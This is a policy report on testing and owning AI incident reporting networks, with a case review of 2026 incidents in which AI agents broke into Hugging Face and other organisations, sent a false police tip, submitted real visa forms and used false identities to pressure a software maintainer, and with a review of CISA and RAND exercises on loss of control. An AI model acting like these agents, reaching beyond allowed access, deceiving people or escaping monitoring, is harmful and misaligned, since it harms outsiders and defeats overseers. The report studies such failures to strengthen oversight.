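# Testing AI Incident Detection and Reporting Networks Before an Emergency, and Deciding Who Owns Them

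## What an AI incident network does, and what testing and owning one mean

An AI incident network consists of the people, monitors, reporting channels and offices involved in noticing, reporting, assessing and acting on AI failures. It includes the engineers who run AI systems, the outsiders affected by those systems, the office that receives reports, and whoever has the authority to stop a system. These people may work for different institutions, and some may never have spoken to each other before an emergency requires it. Testing the network means staging events in it before an emergency to see how far a report gets. Owning it means being legally answerable for whether it works.

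Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly thirty cases of AI agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to a count by an executive of the security firm Mitiga in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

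### One incident, followed through the chain

Suppose that a software company gives an agent the job of repairing faults in a test copy of its billing program. At 2 a.m. on a Monday the agent comes upon a password that somebody left in a file, logs in with it to a supplier's server, and copies customer records that help it to finish the repair. Nobody told it to do this. What happens next depends on six links, each of which is something that a person has to do:

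1. Someone notices. Monitoring software raises an alert within minutes, but nobody reads it until an engineer opens the log at 10 a.m. on Wednesday.
2. Someone recognises that the event is reportable. The engineer has to see that this is more than a bug and that people outside the company need to know. She asks her manager, who asks a lawyer.
3. Someone sends a report. The company does so at 4 p.m. on Friday, to the government office that it believes to be responsible.
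4. The right office receives it. The report lies in a general mailbox over the weekend, and a duty officer opens it at 9 a.m. on Monday.
5. The office assesses it. By mid-afternoon an analyst has worked out that other companies run the same agent with the same permissions.
6. Someone with authority acts. At 5 p.m. the agent's developer, whom the analyst has telephoned, cuts off its network access for every customer.

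The whole process takes 183 hours, nearly all of it in two delays. The detection delay runs from the start of an incident until someone responsible knows of it, which in this case takes 56 hours. The notification delay runs from then until the body that ought to know has been told, which takes another 119 hours. The company took 54 of those hours, and the report sat unread in a mailbox for the other 65. An unopened message doesn't count as notification, so the delay ends only when a person at the office has the report. The two delays should be measured separately because they have different remedies. A better monitor could cut the detection delay from 56 hours to one, but it wouldn't shorten the notification delay.

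Published figures often combine the detection delay and the reporting delay. The same Mitiga executive writes that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, which is a detection delay. The executive also writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach. That figure includes both delays, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI was slow to detect the breach or slow to report it.

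Even a short delay may be too long for some purposes. Participants in a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. In the billing case, the agent had the records before anyone could have stopped it, but a quick report could still have protected the other companies that ran the same agent.

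### Incident, near miss, control incident

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that they differ on whether to count harm that almost happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, whereas the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, counts only events that led to harm. A test of reporting needs a fairly wide definition because the people in the chain have to pass on warnings as well as losses. In this report, an AI incident is therefore an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside the limits set for it, in a way that others need to know about. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so. If the supplier's password had expired the week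 before, the agent's attempt to log in would have been a near miss. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

Incidents also differ in the part the AI system plays. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation to the NIST workshop, separated attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model, from harm caused by its misuse or malfunction. Computer-security offices have long experience with people breaking into systems, but in the billing case the AI system itself broke in.

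In guidance of October 2026, US agencies defined a narrower class of events called control incidents. According to the National Law Review's summary, a control incident is a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits or oversight its operator imposed. If a criminal had hidden the instruction to use the password in a file that the agent read (a trick known as prompt injection), the agencies would treat the action as instructed, and it would not be a control incident, even though the login and the supplier's loss of records would be the same. The engineer reading her log on Wednesday morning might be unable to tell which of the two had happened. This is one reason to treat recognition as a separate link, because a reporting rule that depends on an event's cause requires a judgement that the first person to see the event often cannot make.

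### What earlier assessments found missing

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined the US government in a similar way, using three main scenarios: an AI system escapes human control after speeding up AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. For each, they asked how federal officials would find out and what those officials could then do. They divided preparedness into detection (the government gets the information), escalation (officials see that it is alarming and pass it upwards) and response.

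They found gaps in all three. Under the executive order then in force, developers had to report the results of their safety tests, but a company that discovered a dangerous capability during development, outside any formal test, had no duty to tell anyone. A junior official who received an alarming report might not know whom to give it to, and a senior official might dismiss it because they lacked the background to see why it was alarming. National security officials had only recently begun to consider how to respond to many of the scenarios. Wasil and colleagues recommended, among other things, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, a clearer division of duties between agencies, and regular drills.

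These findings are inferences from invented scenarios, which the paper describes as illustrative. Nobody phoned an agency to see whether the person who answered knew where to send the call. This is a minor criticism of a paper written in 2024, but it means that the paper's claims about escalation are hypotheses, which would be fairly easy to check.

A year later the research institute RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The researchers found that governments had no common framework for analysing or responding to such an event, and that experts disagreed about which capabilities could lead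 to it and what the best warning signs would be. Detection relied on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and where outsiders can obtain and modify a model freely, there may be no monitoring at all.

The most awkward finding about the later links is that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. An analyst could receive a perfect report and still have no rule for deciding whether to alert a minister. The October 2026 definition fills part of this gap, but it is voluntary, and it defines what to report without setting a threshold for declaring an emergency.

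Somani and colleagues also recommend that AI developers hold regular training exercises, whereas Wasil and colleagues wanted drills of the government's own procedures. A company that rehearses alone can test whether its engineers notice and recognise an incident, but not whether anyone in government reads its report. Research on the later steps has not caught up either. As recently as May 2026, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) described the literature as dealing almost exclusively with prevention and with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend.

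### Why a quiet record proves little

An office can't judge a network by its ordinary results alone, because it sees only the reports that reach it. If *N* incidents occur in a year, and a fraction *q* of them get through noticing, recognition, sending and receipt, the office counts *N* × *q* reports but doesn't know *N* or *q*. Four reports may mean that the network caught four of five incidents or four of forty. A year without reports is as consistent with a broken network as with a safe year.

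A chain can be unreliable even when each link usually works. If each of the six links works nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole chain works 0.9⁶ of the time, or about 53 per cent. The nine-in-ten figure is assumed, not measured, but the example shows why asking each office whether its own part usually works is not enough.

A staged event avoids this difficulty because the testers know *N*, having created the events themselves. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests on computer networks, with staff playing the attackers at the organisation's request. Bennet (2026) reports on two of these tests in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*. At one organisation, the testers broke into several workstations, widened their access and moved on to further systems, and the security staff flagged none of it.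 At the other, the staff caught and isolated the first attempt. Results from two organisations that volunteered can't establish a failure rate for others. But to the staff who missed everything, the intrusion looked the same as no intrusion until the test revealed it.

Statistics on real incidents also leave out the incidents that nobody detected. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. This is good evidence that a network relying on monitors alone would miss a great deal, but it is no evidence about the incidents that both people and monitors missed.

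Faults in a reporting network are harder to notice when serious reports are rare. A busy emergency service discovers a dead telephone line within the hour. But if an office expects only a handful of serious reports a year, the officer who knew the procedure may have left months ago without anyone noticing that the knowledge is missing.

### The kinds of exercise

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) sets out the terms that American emergency planners share for staged events. It mainly divides exercises into those in which people talk about what they would do and those in which they do some of it. The comparison below applies each kind of exercise to the six links. It also includes a kind that is not on the planners' list, the planted incident, which is a harmless staged event that testers put into the network without pointing it out.

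| Exercise | What the participants do | Links that they use for real |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Discuss an invented scenario with a facilitator | None |
| Drill | Carry out a single function, usually in one organisation | One, for example sending |
| Functional | Handle an invented event in real time through their real channels, while the movement of people and equipment is usually only simulated | Recognition, sending, receipt, assessment, and the decision to act |
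| Full-scale | Respond in real time across several organisations, and move people and equipment | The same, and action itself |
| Planted incident | Go about their ordinary work while testers stage a harmless event | Noticing and recognition, and as many later links as the testers allow |

A tabletop exercise is inexpensive and can expose a bad plan. For example, two agencies may discover that each expected the other to answer the hotline. Testing whether the hotline works takes a drill, and *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), requires clear procedures and trained staff for every drill. Evaluators cannot fairly fault an analyst for failing to declare an emergency if no one has defined what counts as one. Where those thresholds are missing, as RAND found, the tabletop has to come first.

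Functional and full-scale exercises use far more of the chain, but they commonly skip detection, which comes first. Staff called controllers tell the players about invented events from a prepared list, so the exercise doesn't measure how long the players would have taken to notice the incident. Only an event that the players must find themselves can measure that delay.

In a "no-notice" test, participants do not know in advance when the test will happen. Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises can all be run this way. Under the usual American procedure, players attend a briefing before the exercise starts, and a duty officer briefed at eight will be watching the mailbox at nine. An exercise announced this way would miss a delay like the 65 hours in the billing case, because it measures how the office performs when it expects a report.

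### Observers, evaluators and owners

The word "observer" has at least three uses in this field. An incident observer is a person or body, civilian or official, that may notice a real incident and report it, as the engineer did and the supplier's staff might have. An exercise evaluator watches an exercise and scores it without taking part. In the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, a plain "observer" is a visitor who may watch selected parts of an exercise. An incident observer can be a player in a test, and must be one if the test covers noticing, but a person who is playing cannot also score the result.

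Ownership similarly needs to be separated from funding and operation. The owner of a network is the body legally answerable for it, the funder pays for it, and the operator runs it from day to day. One body may fill all three roles, or they may be split. Suppose that a ministry owns the reporting office in the billing case, a levy on AI companies funds it, and a contractor answers the mailbox. When the weekend delay is discovered, the contractor replies that its contract covers only weekdays, the companies reply that nobody asked them to pay for more, and the ministry replies that it had no budget, and all three may be right. Another body may pay for an exercise, since an exercise sponsor can fund and host a test of a network it does not own.

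The after-action report, the written findings of an exercise, connects testing to ownership because it should state what went wrong, who must fix it and by when. Evaluators can identify the faults, but only someone with authority over the people concerned can assign the repairs and set deadlines. That authority tends to stop at the boundaries of a company or agency, and an incident network crosses those boundaries. Contracts can extend it a little. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notifications and vendor responsibilities. But a contract binds only its parties, and the supplier in the billing case had no contract with the developer of the agent that copied its records.

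## How reporting worked in the AI agent incidents of 2026

The billing case and its delays were fictional. In 2026 AI agents caused real incidents, and enough dates have been published for several of them to time the same steps. These cases form an unplanned test of reporting, which is more realistic than most exercises because the participants had no warning. But because nobody staged the incidents, their total number is unknown, and the table can include only those that came to light.

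### The dates and the delays

In the table, an incident begins with the first act that affected an outsider. The detection delay runs from that act until the developer "knew", meaning its staff had linked the event to their own agents. The notification delay runs from that point until the developer told the affected party. Where only the month is known, the delay is a range, and "late September" means the 20th onward. A dash means the date is missing.

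| Incident | Began | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public learned | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | 9 days | Under 1 day |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September | 10 September | – | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
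| Three organisations (Anthropic) | April | 24 July | 27 July, for two of them | – | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 3 days for two of them |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 8 October | 9 October | 112–152 days for the May form | 8–18 days |
| Philadelphia police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |
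| Google's case | May | – | – | – | September | – | – |
| UK AI Security Institute's test runs | 25–28 July | – | – | The institute is itself a government body | 4 August | – | – |

Some of these dates are more reliable than others. The dates for Hugging Face and the three organisations come from the companies' own reports, and the dates for the police tip come from a police statement. The visa dates come from what officials told the press. Only PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a piece on an opinion site, dates Anthropic's contact with the State Department to 8 October. The same piece places the August applications in 2025, while MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, places them in 2026.

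In all five cases where both delays are known, detection took longer than notification. The detection delay, as measured here, includes any time when staff had the evidence but misread it, which happened more than once at OpenAI. The longer detection delays therefore don't by themselves show that the monitors were at fault.

### Hugging Face: staff saw the signs and misjudged them

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to help separate real signals from routine noise. It did so within days of the attack's start, but the exact date is unclear. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to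 tell Hugging Face*, the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. OpenAI's dates suggest that the attack ended on Monday 13 July, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July, the day the attack began.

Hugging Face then had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It switched to an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours. It also told law enforcement, but it couldn't tell the developer because it didn't know whose agents they were.

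After reading the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. (OpenAI's technical report dates this enquiry to 17 July, but Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) dates it to 16 July.) Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to one of their own evaluations. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

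For four days, Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack, while OpenAI, whose AI was responsible, was asking Hugging Face whether it should worry. The police had a complaint, but the companies identified the source by contacting each other directly. The reporting failed because it was unclear whom to tell, and it is hard to see what Hugging Face could have done better. An office that received reports from both companies could have matched them sooner, but only if OpenAI had sent one.

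OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs on three earlier occasions, according to a technical report the company published on 26 August. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of an internal software store. They opened a security incident and took the store offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later.

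Each time, somebody noticed the activity but did not recognize its significance. Information also failed to reach senior staff. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the software store as a message board, yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Wasil and colleagues had worried about a junior official who does not know whom to alert, and a company can evidently have the same problem internally.

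These earlier signs also suggest that the nine-day figure understates the delay. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that, under the US guidance of October 2026, a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the developer. By that standard, OpenAI arguably had something to report on 5 July, six days before the intrusion. Measured from 26 May, the delay before OpenAI told Hugging Face was 55 days. In fairness to the people on call, an evaluation that asks models to attack computer systems will set off alarming alerts even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

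The independent review of the incident did not cover these decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and they concentrated on how the agents collaborated. The May and June warnings, the security incident of 5 July and the response of 19 and 20 July all fall outside those dates. Outsiders depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of who knew what and when, although the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings.

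OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since installed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but people had already received the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so a new rule for responders is more relevant. They are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is uncertain whether this rule would have helped on 27 June, because the responders thought they had an explanation and might have dismissed the alert anyway.

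### Anthropic's three organisations: the evidence sat in unread records

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, starting in April. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the day the search began, identified the three incidents on Friday 24 July and sent notices on Monday 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. It was still trying to reach the third when it published on 30 July.

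Neither the developer nor the victims noticed the attacks at the time. One model attacked the same company in four separate runs, and its written reasoning in each run eventually stated that the target was real, so anyone who read the transcripts would have known. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring could have revealed the problem sooner, as could a more thorough reading of the logs by Anthropic or by Irregular, the contractor whose test environment it used.

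Outside security systems did react in one case, when a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 systems. The removal protected other users, but Anthropic learned of the package only from its July search.

The conclusion that nobody noticed is provisional. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asks whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular saw anomalous activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The office repeated the first question because Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed it. If someone did see such activity, the failure was in recognizing what it meant, as at OpenAI, and that failure explains part of the detection delay of 85 days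 or more.

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models had been told that they had no internet access when they did, and Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a September reassessment, Anthropic also identified two recurring alignment problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks.

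Anthropic told the victims before the cause was settled. If it had waited, they would have heard in September at the earliest. Reporting rules encourage this kind of delay when they require someone to establish first whether the model or its operator was to blame.

### The police tip and the visa forms: routine filters hid the incident

On 18 July a Claude model, in a test that involved randomly selected websites, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The website's filter marked it as spam, and it never reached an investigator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" was unacceptable. The delay was 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to tell the police. Hoefer measures these two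 periods separately, and the complaint would have been more precise if the police had done the same, because the first period depended on Anthropic's monitoring and the second on its choice of when to report.

A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application submitted the real one, once in May and 19 times in August. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that the department processed none of the applications because all were incomplete. Anthropic discovered these and other incidents in late September. On 9 October it contacted the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which told AI companies the same day that reporting such incidents was compulsory.

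The August applications are troubling because Anthropic was already searching its transcripts by then. According to a passage quoted by PJ Media, the company began with cybersecurity tests, in which internet access should have been off, and only later searched tests that allowed access by design. That order made sense if the aim was to find the worst cases first, but it meant the search did not initially cover ordinary form-filling, which the model continued to do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending the company's offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its agents.

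In Philadelphia and at the State Department, the routine checks that prevented harm also hid the incident. People usually don't read what a spam filter catches, and an incomplete visa form looks like an applicant's carelessness. Nobody at either institution is known to have suspected an AI system before Anthropic contacted them. Neither institution could have reported the event, and a search of their records for AI incidents would have found nothing.

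Less is known about what happened between discovery and notification. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations that its models had breached in July, but nine days to notify the police about the fake murder tip. It probably thought the tip less urgent, since it can't have had much trouble working out whom to call when the tip had gone to a police website. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an AFP report in Khaleej Times, quotes the company's view that the newly revealed incidents had "minimal real-world impact". Hoefer suggests that companies may also delay because a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what they knew and when, but there is no evidence that this slowed Anthropic.

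According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's report of 9 October did not name the outside bodies, and the company said some of them had asked not to be named. The police and the State Department identified themselves. Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic switched off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### The Medicare portal and Google's case: the developer knew and others did not

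An OpenAI agent gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Mitiga executive gives the 84 days from access to notification as a single figure, which these dates split into detection and notification. Detection took 44 days and notification 40 if OpenAI found out on 1 August, or 74 and 10 days if it found out on 31 August.

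Even the lower figure for notification is longer than the nine days Anthropic spent on the police tip, and the higher one would be the worst in the table. The exact day in August therefore matters more for judging OpenAI's conduct than the total does. An Australian hearing took up the case on 6 October. It is unclear from the dates alone whether OpenAI hesitated to tell the government or spent the time looking for the right office. A foreign company that has never dealt with the agency behind a portal might plausibly have to search for the right office, and a published contact point would fix that problem but not hesitation.

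Google's case dates from May, and the company confirmed it in September, at least 93 days later, after a press report. Google may have told the affected party or a government privately before then. But the public learned of the case from the press, which is not part of any reporting procedure.

### The British test runs: the evaluator reported on itself

The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, was the quickest to report publicly among the organisations running the agents. It ran a cybersecurity exercise between 25 and 28 July and reported on 4 August that some agents had acted against real projects and people online. That was seven to ten days after the runs, compared with 83 days for the Philadelphia tip. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, gives the figures as 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs,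 with no resulting harm found.

The institute had some advantages. It was studying what the agents did, so someone had a reason to read the records promptly. It also had no customers to lose, and it reported two weeks after OpenAI's announcement had put evaluators on alert. One case isn't enough to show which of these advantages mattered.

In one run, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. He refused. He was an unusually well-placed incident observer, in the sense used earlier, but he had no obvious way of knowing that the people pressuring him were an AI agent in a British government test. To him it would have looked like an ordinary attempt at sabotage. If he had reported it, he would probably have gone to the platform that hosts the project, and the platform would have had to work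 out for itself that the institute should be told.

Anthropic stressed that the test used "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific restrictions on internet use, and said there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment, according to KRDO (2026), a US broadcaster that carried CNN's report. OpenAI acknowledged actions outside the test environment that the exercise did not require, and promised to work on shared practices for risky evaluations. The test conditions are a good reason not to read 10 in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale. They matter less for reporting, because the maintainer needed to know what had approached him whatever the conditions were.

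### How the cases came to light

Hugging Face is the only affected party in these cases known to have recognised an attack before the developer told it. However, its notice of 16 July did not lead OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI's own systems raised the alert on 19 July, with no indication at the time of a link to Hugging Face, and the credentials that staff found the next day would probably have led them to Hugging Face even without the notice.

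The public announcement of 21 July mattered more. Anthropic writes that it started its search in response to that announcement, and it found breaches that had gone unnoticed since April. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked, and two of its three victims had seen nothing that would have prompted them to ask. A confidential channel between a developer and its victim doesn't prompt other developers to search for similar breaches unless whoever receives the report warns them.

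The number of known incidents therefore depends heavily on who has searched. The Mitiga executive's count of roughly thirty covers four companies that disclosed something, and leaves out developers that have never examined their transcripts. A low figure for any one company may mean that it controls its agents well or that it searched only briefly. Anthropic found more incidents as it searched further. Its first review found three, and a wider scan, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, added a fourth. When the company then looked for less serious behaviour, it found the police tip, the visa forms and other cases.

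## The AI exercises held so far: CISA in 2024 and RAND in 2025–2026

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, ran an exercise simulating an AI incident in June 2024 and held another later that year. OpenAI took part in the first, two years before its agents broke into Hugging Face. RAND has since run exercises on larger simulated crises with officials and analysts in the United States and Europe. All of these were tabletop exercises, so nobody sent a real report. They are still the main published evidence of how officials and companies expect to handle an AI emergency together, and several of the findings matched what later went wrong in 2026.

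### CISA's two exercises

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which the agency plans with companies and other governments, led the first exercise on 13 June 2024. It lasted four hours and took place at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA described it in a press release as the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents, and said more than 50 AI experts took part. The agency named 13 companies as participants, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, and five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. OpenAI was the only company named among the four developers that disclosed agent incidents in 2026, though CISA's list ended with "other leading technology firms".

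CISA did not release the scenario at first. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) described it only as a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. CISA later published the scenario on a web page, *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which also lists the objectives. Participants had to explore what information they could share during a multi-stage incident, and by what procedures, and look for weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

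As far as the public descriptions show, the AI system in the scenario was the target of an attack, whereas in most of the 2026 incidents the AI system did the damage. OpenAI had therefore practised being the victim of an incident before it became the source of one in July 2026. The practice still had some use, since both situations require a company to tell outsiders something embarrassing at short notice. But a company under attack knows that it has an incident, while OpenAI's staff saw the signs of one in May and June 2026 and didn't recognise it.

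The most practical result was better contacts between government and companies. Clayton Romans, then associate director of the JCDC, told Axios that the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to call at companies when an AI incident happens, and helped companies learn whom to call in government. For four days in July 2026, Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. An office with a current contact list could have called every large developer in an afternoon and asked each whether it was running cyber evaluations that week. OpenAI might still have answered that it saw no connection, but the question would have given its staff a reason to look.

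Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, hosted the second exercise later in 2024. Participants, including critical infrastructure operators who were adding AI to their systems, tried out a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. This was a more thorough test than the first because participants had a written procedure to critique. CISA says about 150 specialists attended the two exercises in total.

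In the blog post *Thoughts*, Lucas, who supports the project and appears to have taken part, writes that CISA ran the exercise well and should hold more of them. But he considers "information sharing" too broad a problem for one group to solve. A cloud provider, a seller of security products and the Justice Department hold different data and face different risks, and a group that admits them all may put a company in the same group as its customers, suppliers and competitors. Companies might then have a good channel for sharing information and still not use it, because they think the risks outweigh the benefits.

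If he is right, a tabletop exercise can't reveal the problem. A company reveals nothing sensitive by describing an invented breach in front of its competitors, so its openness during the exercise is poor evidence of what it would do after a real one. Even a functional exercise would be a better measure of how quickly companies can share information than of their willingness to share it.

Lucas also doubts that AI incidents differ much from other security incidents and expects each field's existing arrangements to adapt. The events of 2026 partly support him. Ordinary security at Hugging Face and PyPI limited the damage, but it did little to help anyone identify the developer.

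### The playbook and the team behind it

CISA published the finished AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. The agency uses it to invite AI developers, providers and users to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems, and to explain what it may do with that information. CISA stresses that sharing is voluntary.

The playbook's scope is narrower than an incident network needs. As its title indicates, CISA wrote it for cybersecurity. Hugging Face, as the victim of a break-in, plainly could have used it. It is less clear that anyone at Anthropic would have thought of it after discovering a false murder tip, which went to a police department and involved no theft or break-in.

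The legal protection for those who share information was also uncertain, because the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which provides it, was due to expire on 30 September 2025, as Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) noted that June. When the law may lapse, a cautious company will ask its lawyers before each report whether the protection still applies.

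The JCDC shrank soon after the playbook appeared. In July 2025 Cybersecurity Dive reported that it had gone from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, after the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract in time. The figures come from people who spoke anonymously, but a second source confirmed the loss of more than 100. The JCDC had only a small federal staff, and contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and helped maintain its relations with other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but declined to identify them. It is unclear what became of JCDC.AI, the planning group that had led the work on the playbook.

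Later reports describe continuing strain at CISA. Stanford CIS (2025) reported that about a third of the agency's employees were still at work during the October 2025 government shutdown. In April 2026, Federal News Network (2026) reported that CISA's cyber partnerships faced a "standstill" amid cuts. By that autumn, CISA had no visible part in the White House's new AI task force, according to Geller (2026).

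The main product of the first exercise was knowledge of whom to call. Individual people held that knowledge, and some of it probably left with the contractors. A printed procedure is still usable after a staff cut, but some of the phone numbers in it may be out of date. It is unclear whether CISA has updated the playbook regularly, as it promised. Calling every number on the contact list would show how many still work, and would take about a day.

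On 30 November 2026, CISA urged organisations to exercise their incident response plans regularly and to name the people who have authority to contain an attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The two AI tabletop exercises that CISA lists on its own page both date from 2024.

### RAND's games in the United States

CISA brought together the kind of people who would send and receive reports. RAND's games, part of a series called "Day After AGI", cover the last two steps in the chain, in which someone assesses a report and someone with authority acts on it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI system that, on one common definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. RAND designed the games to last two hours and need no preparation so it could repeat them with many groups. In the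 versions described here, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four games that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025, using a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the intelligence agencies can't say who is responsible. The players discuss what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents, which don't communicate, are now spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories.

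The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and, in that case, wanted to prevent any move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They couldn't prepare for a confrontation with China while asking for its close cooperation, so they wanted a faster way to trace an attack. They also looked for steps that would be right in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

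The game's designers decided in advance that the answer would come after a week. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. The players also wanted to know whether an AI attack was deliberate or accidental, and the US definition of a control incident requires a similar judgement.

The players expected the government to depend on the owners of the affected networks for evidence of what the agents were doing, and on AI companies, which employed most of the people able to interpret it. Some wanted the government to build its own capacity for rapid analysis, while others preferred a standing arrangement with the companies.

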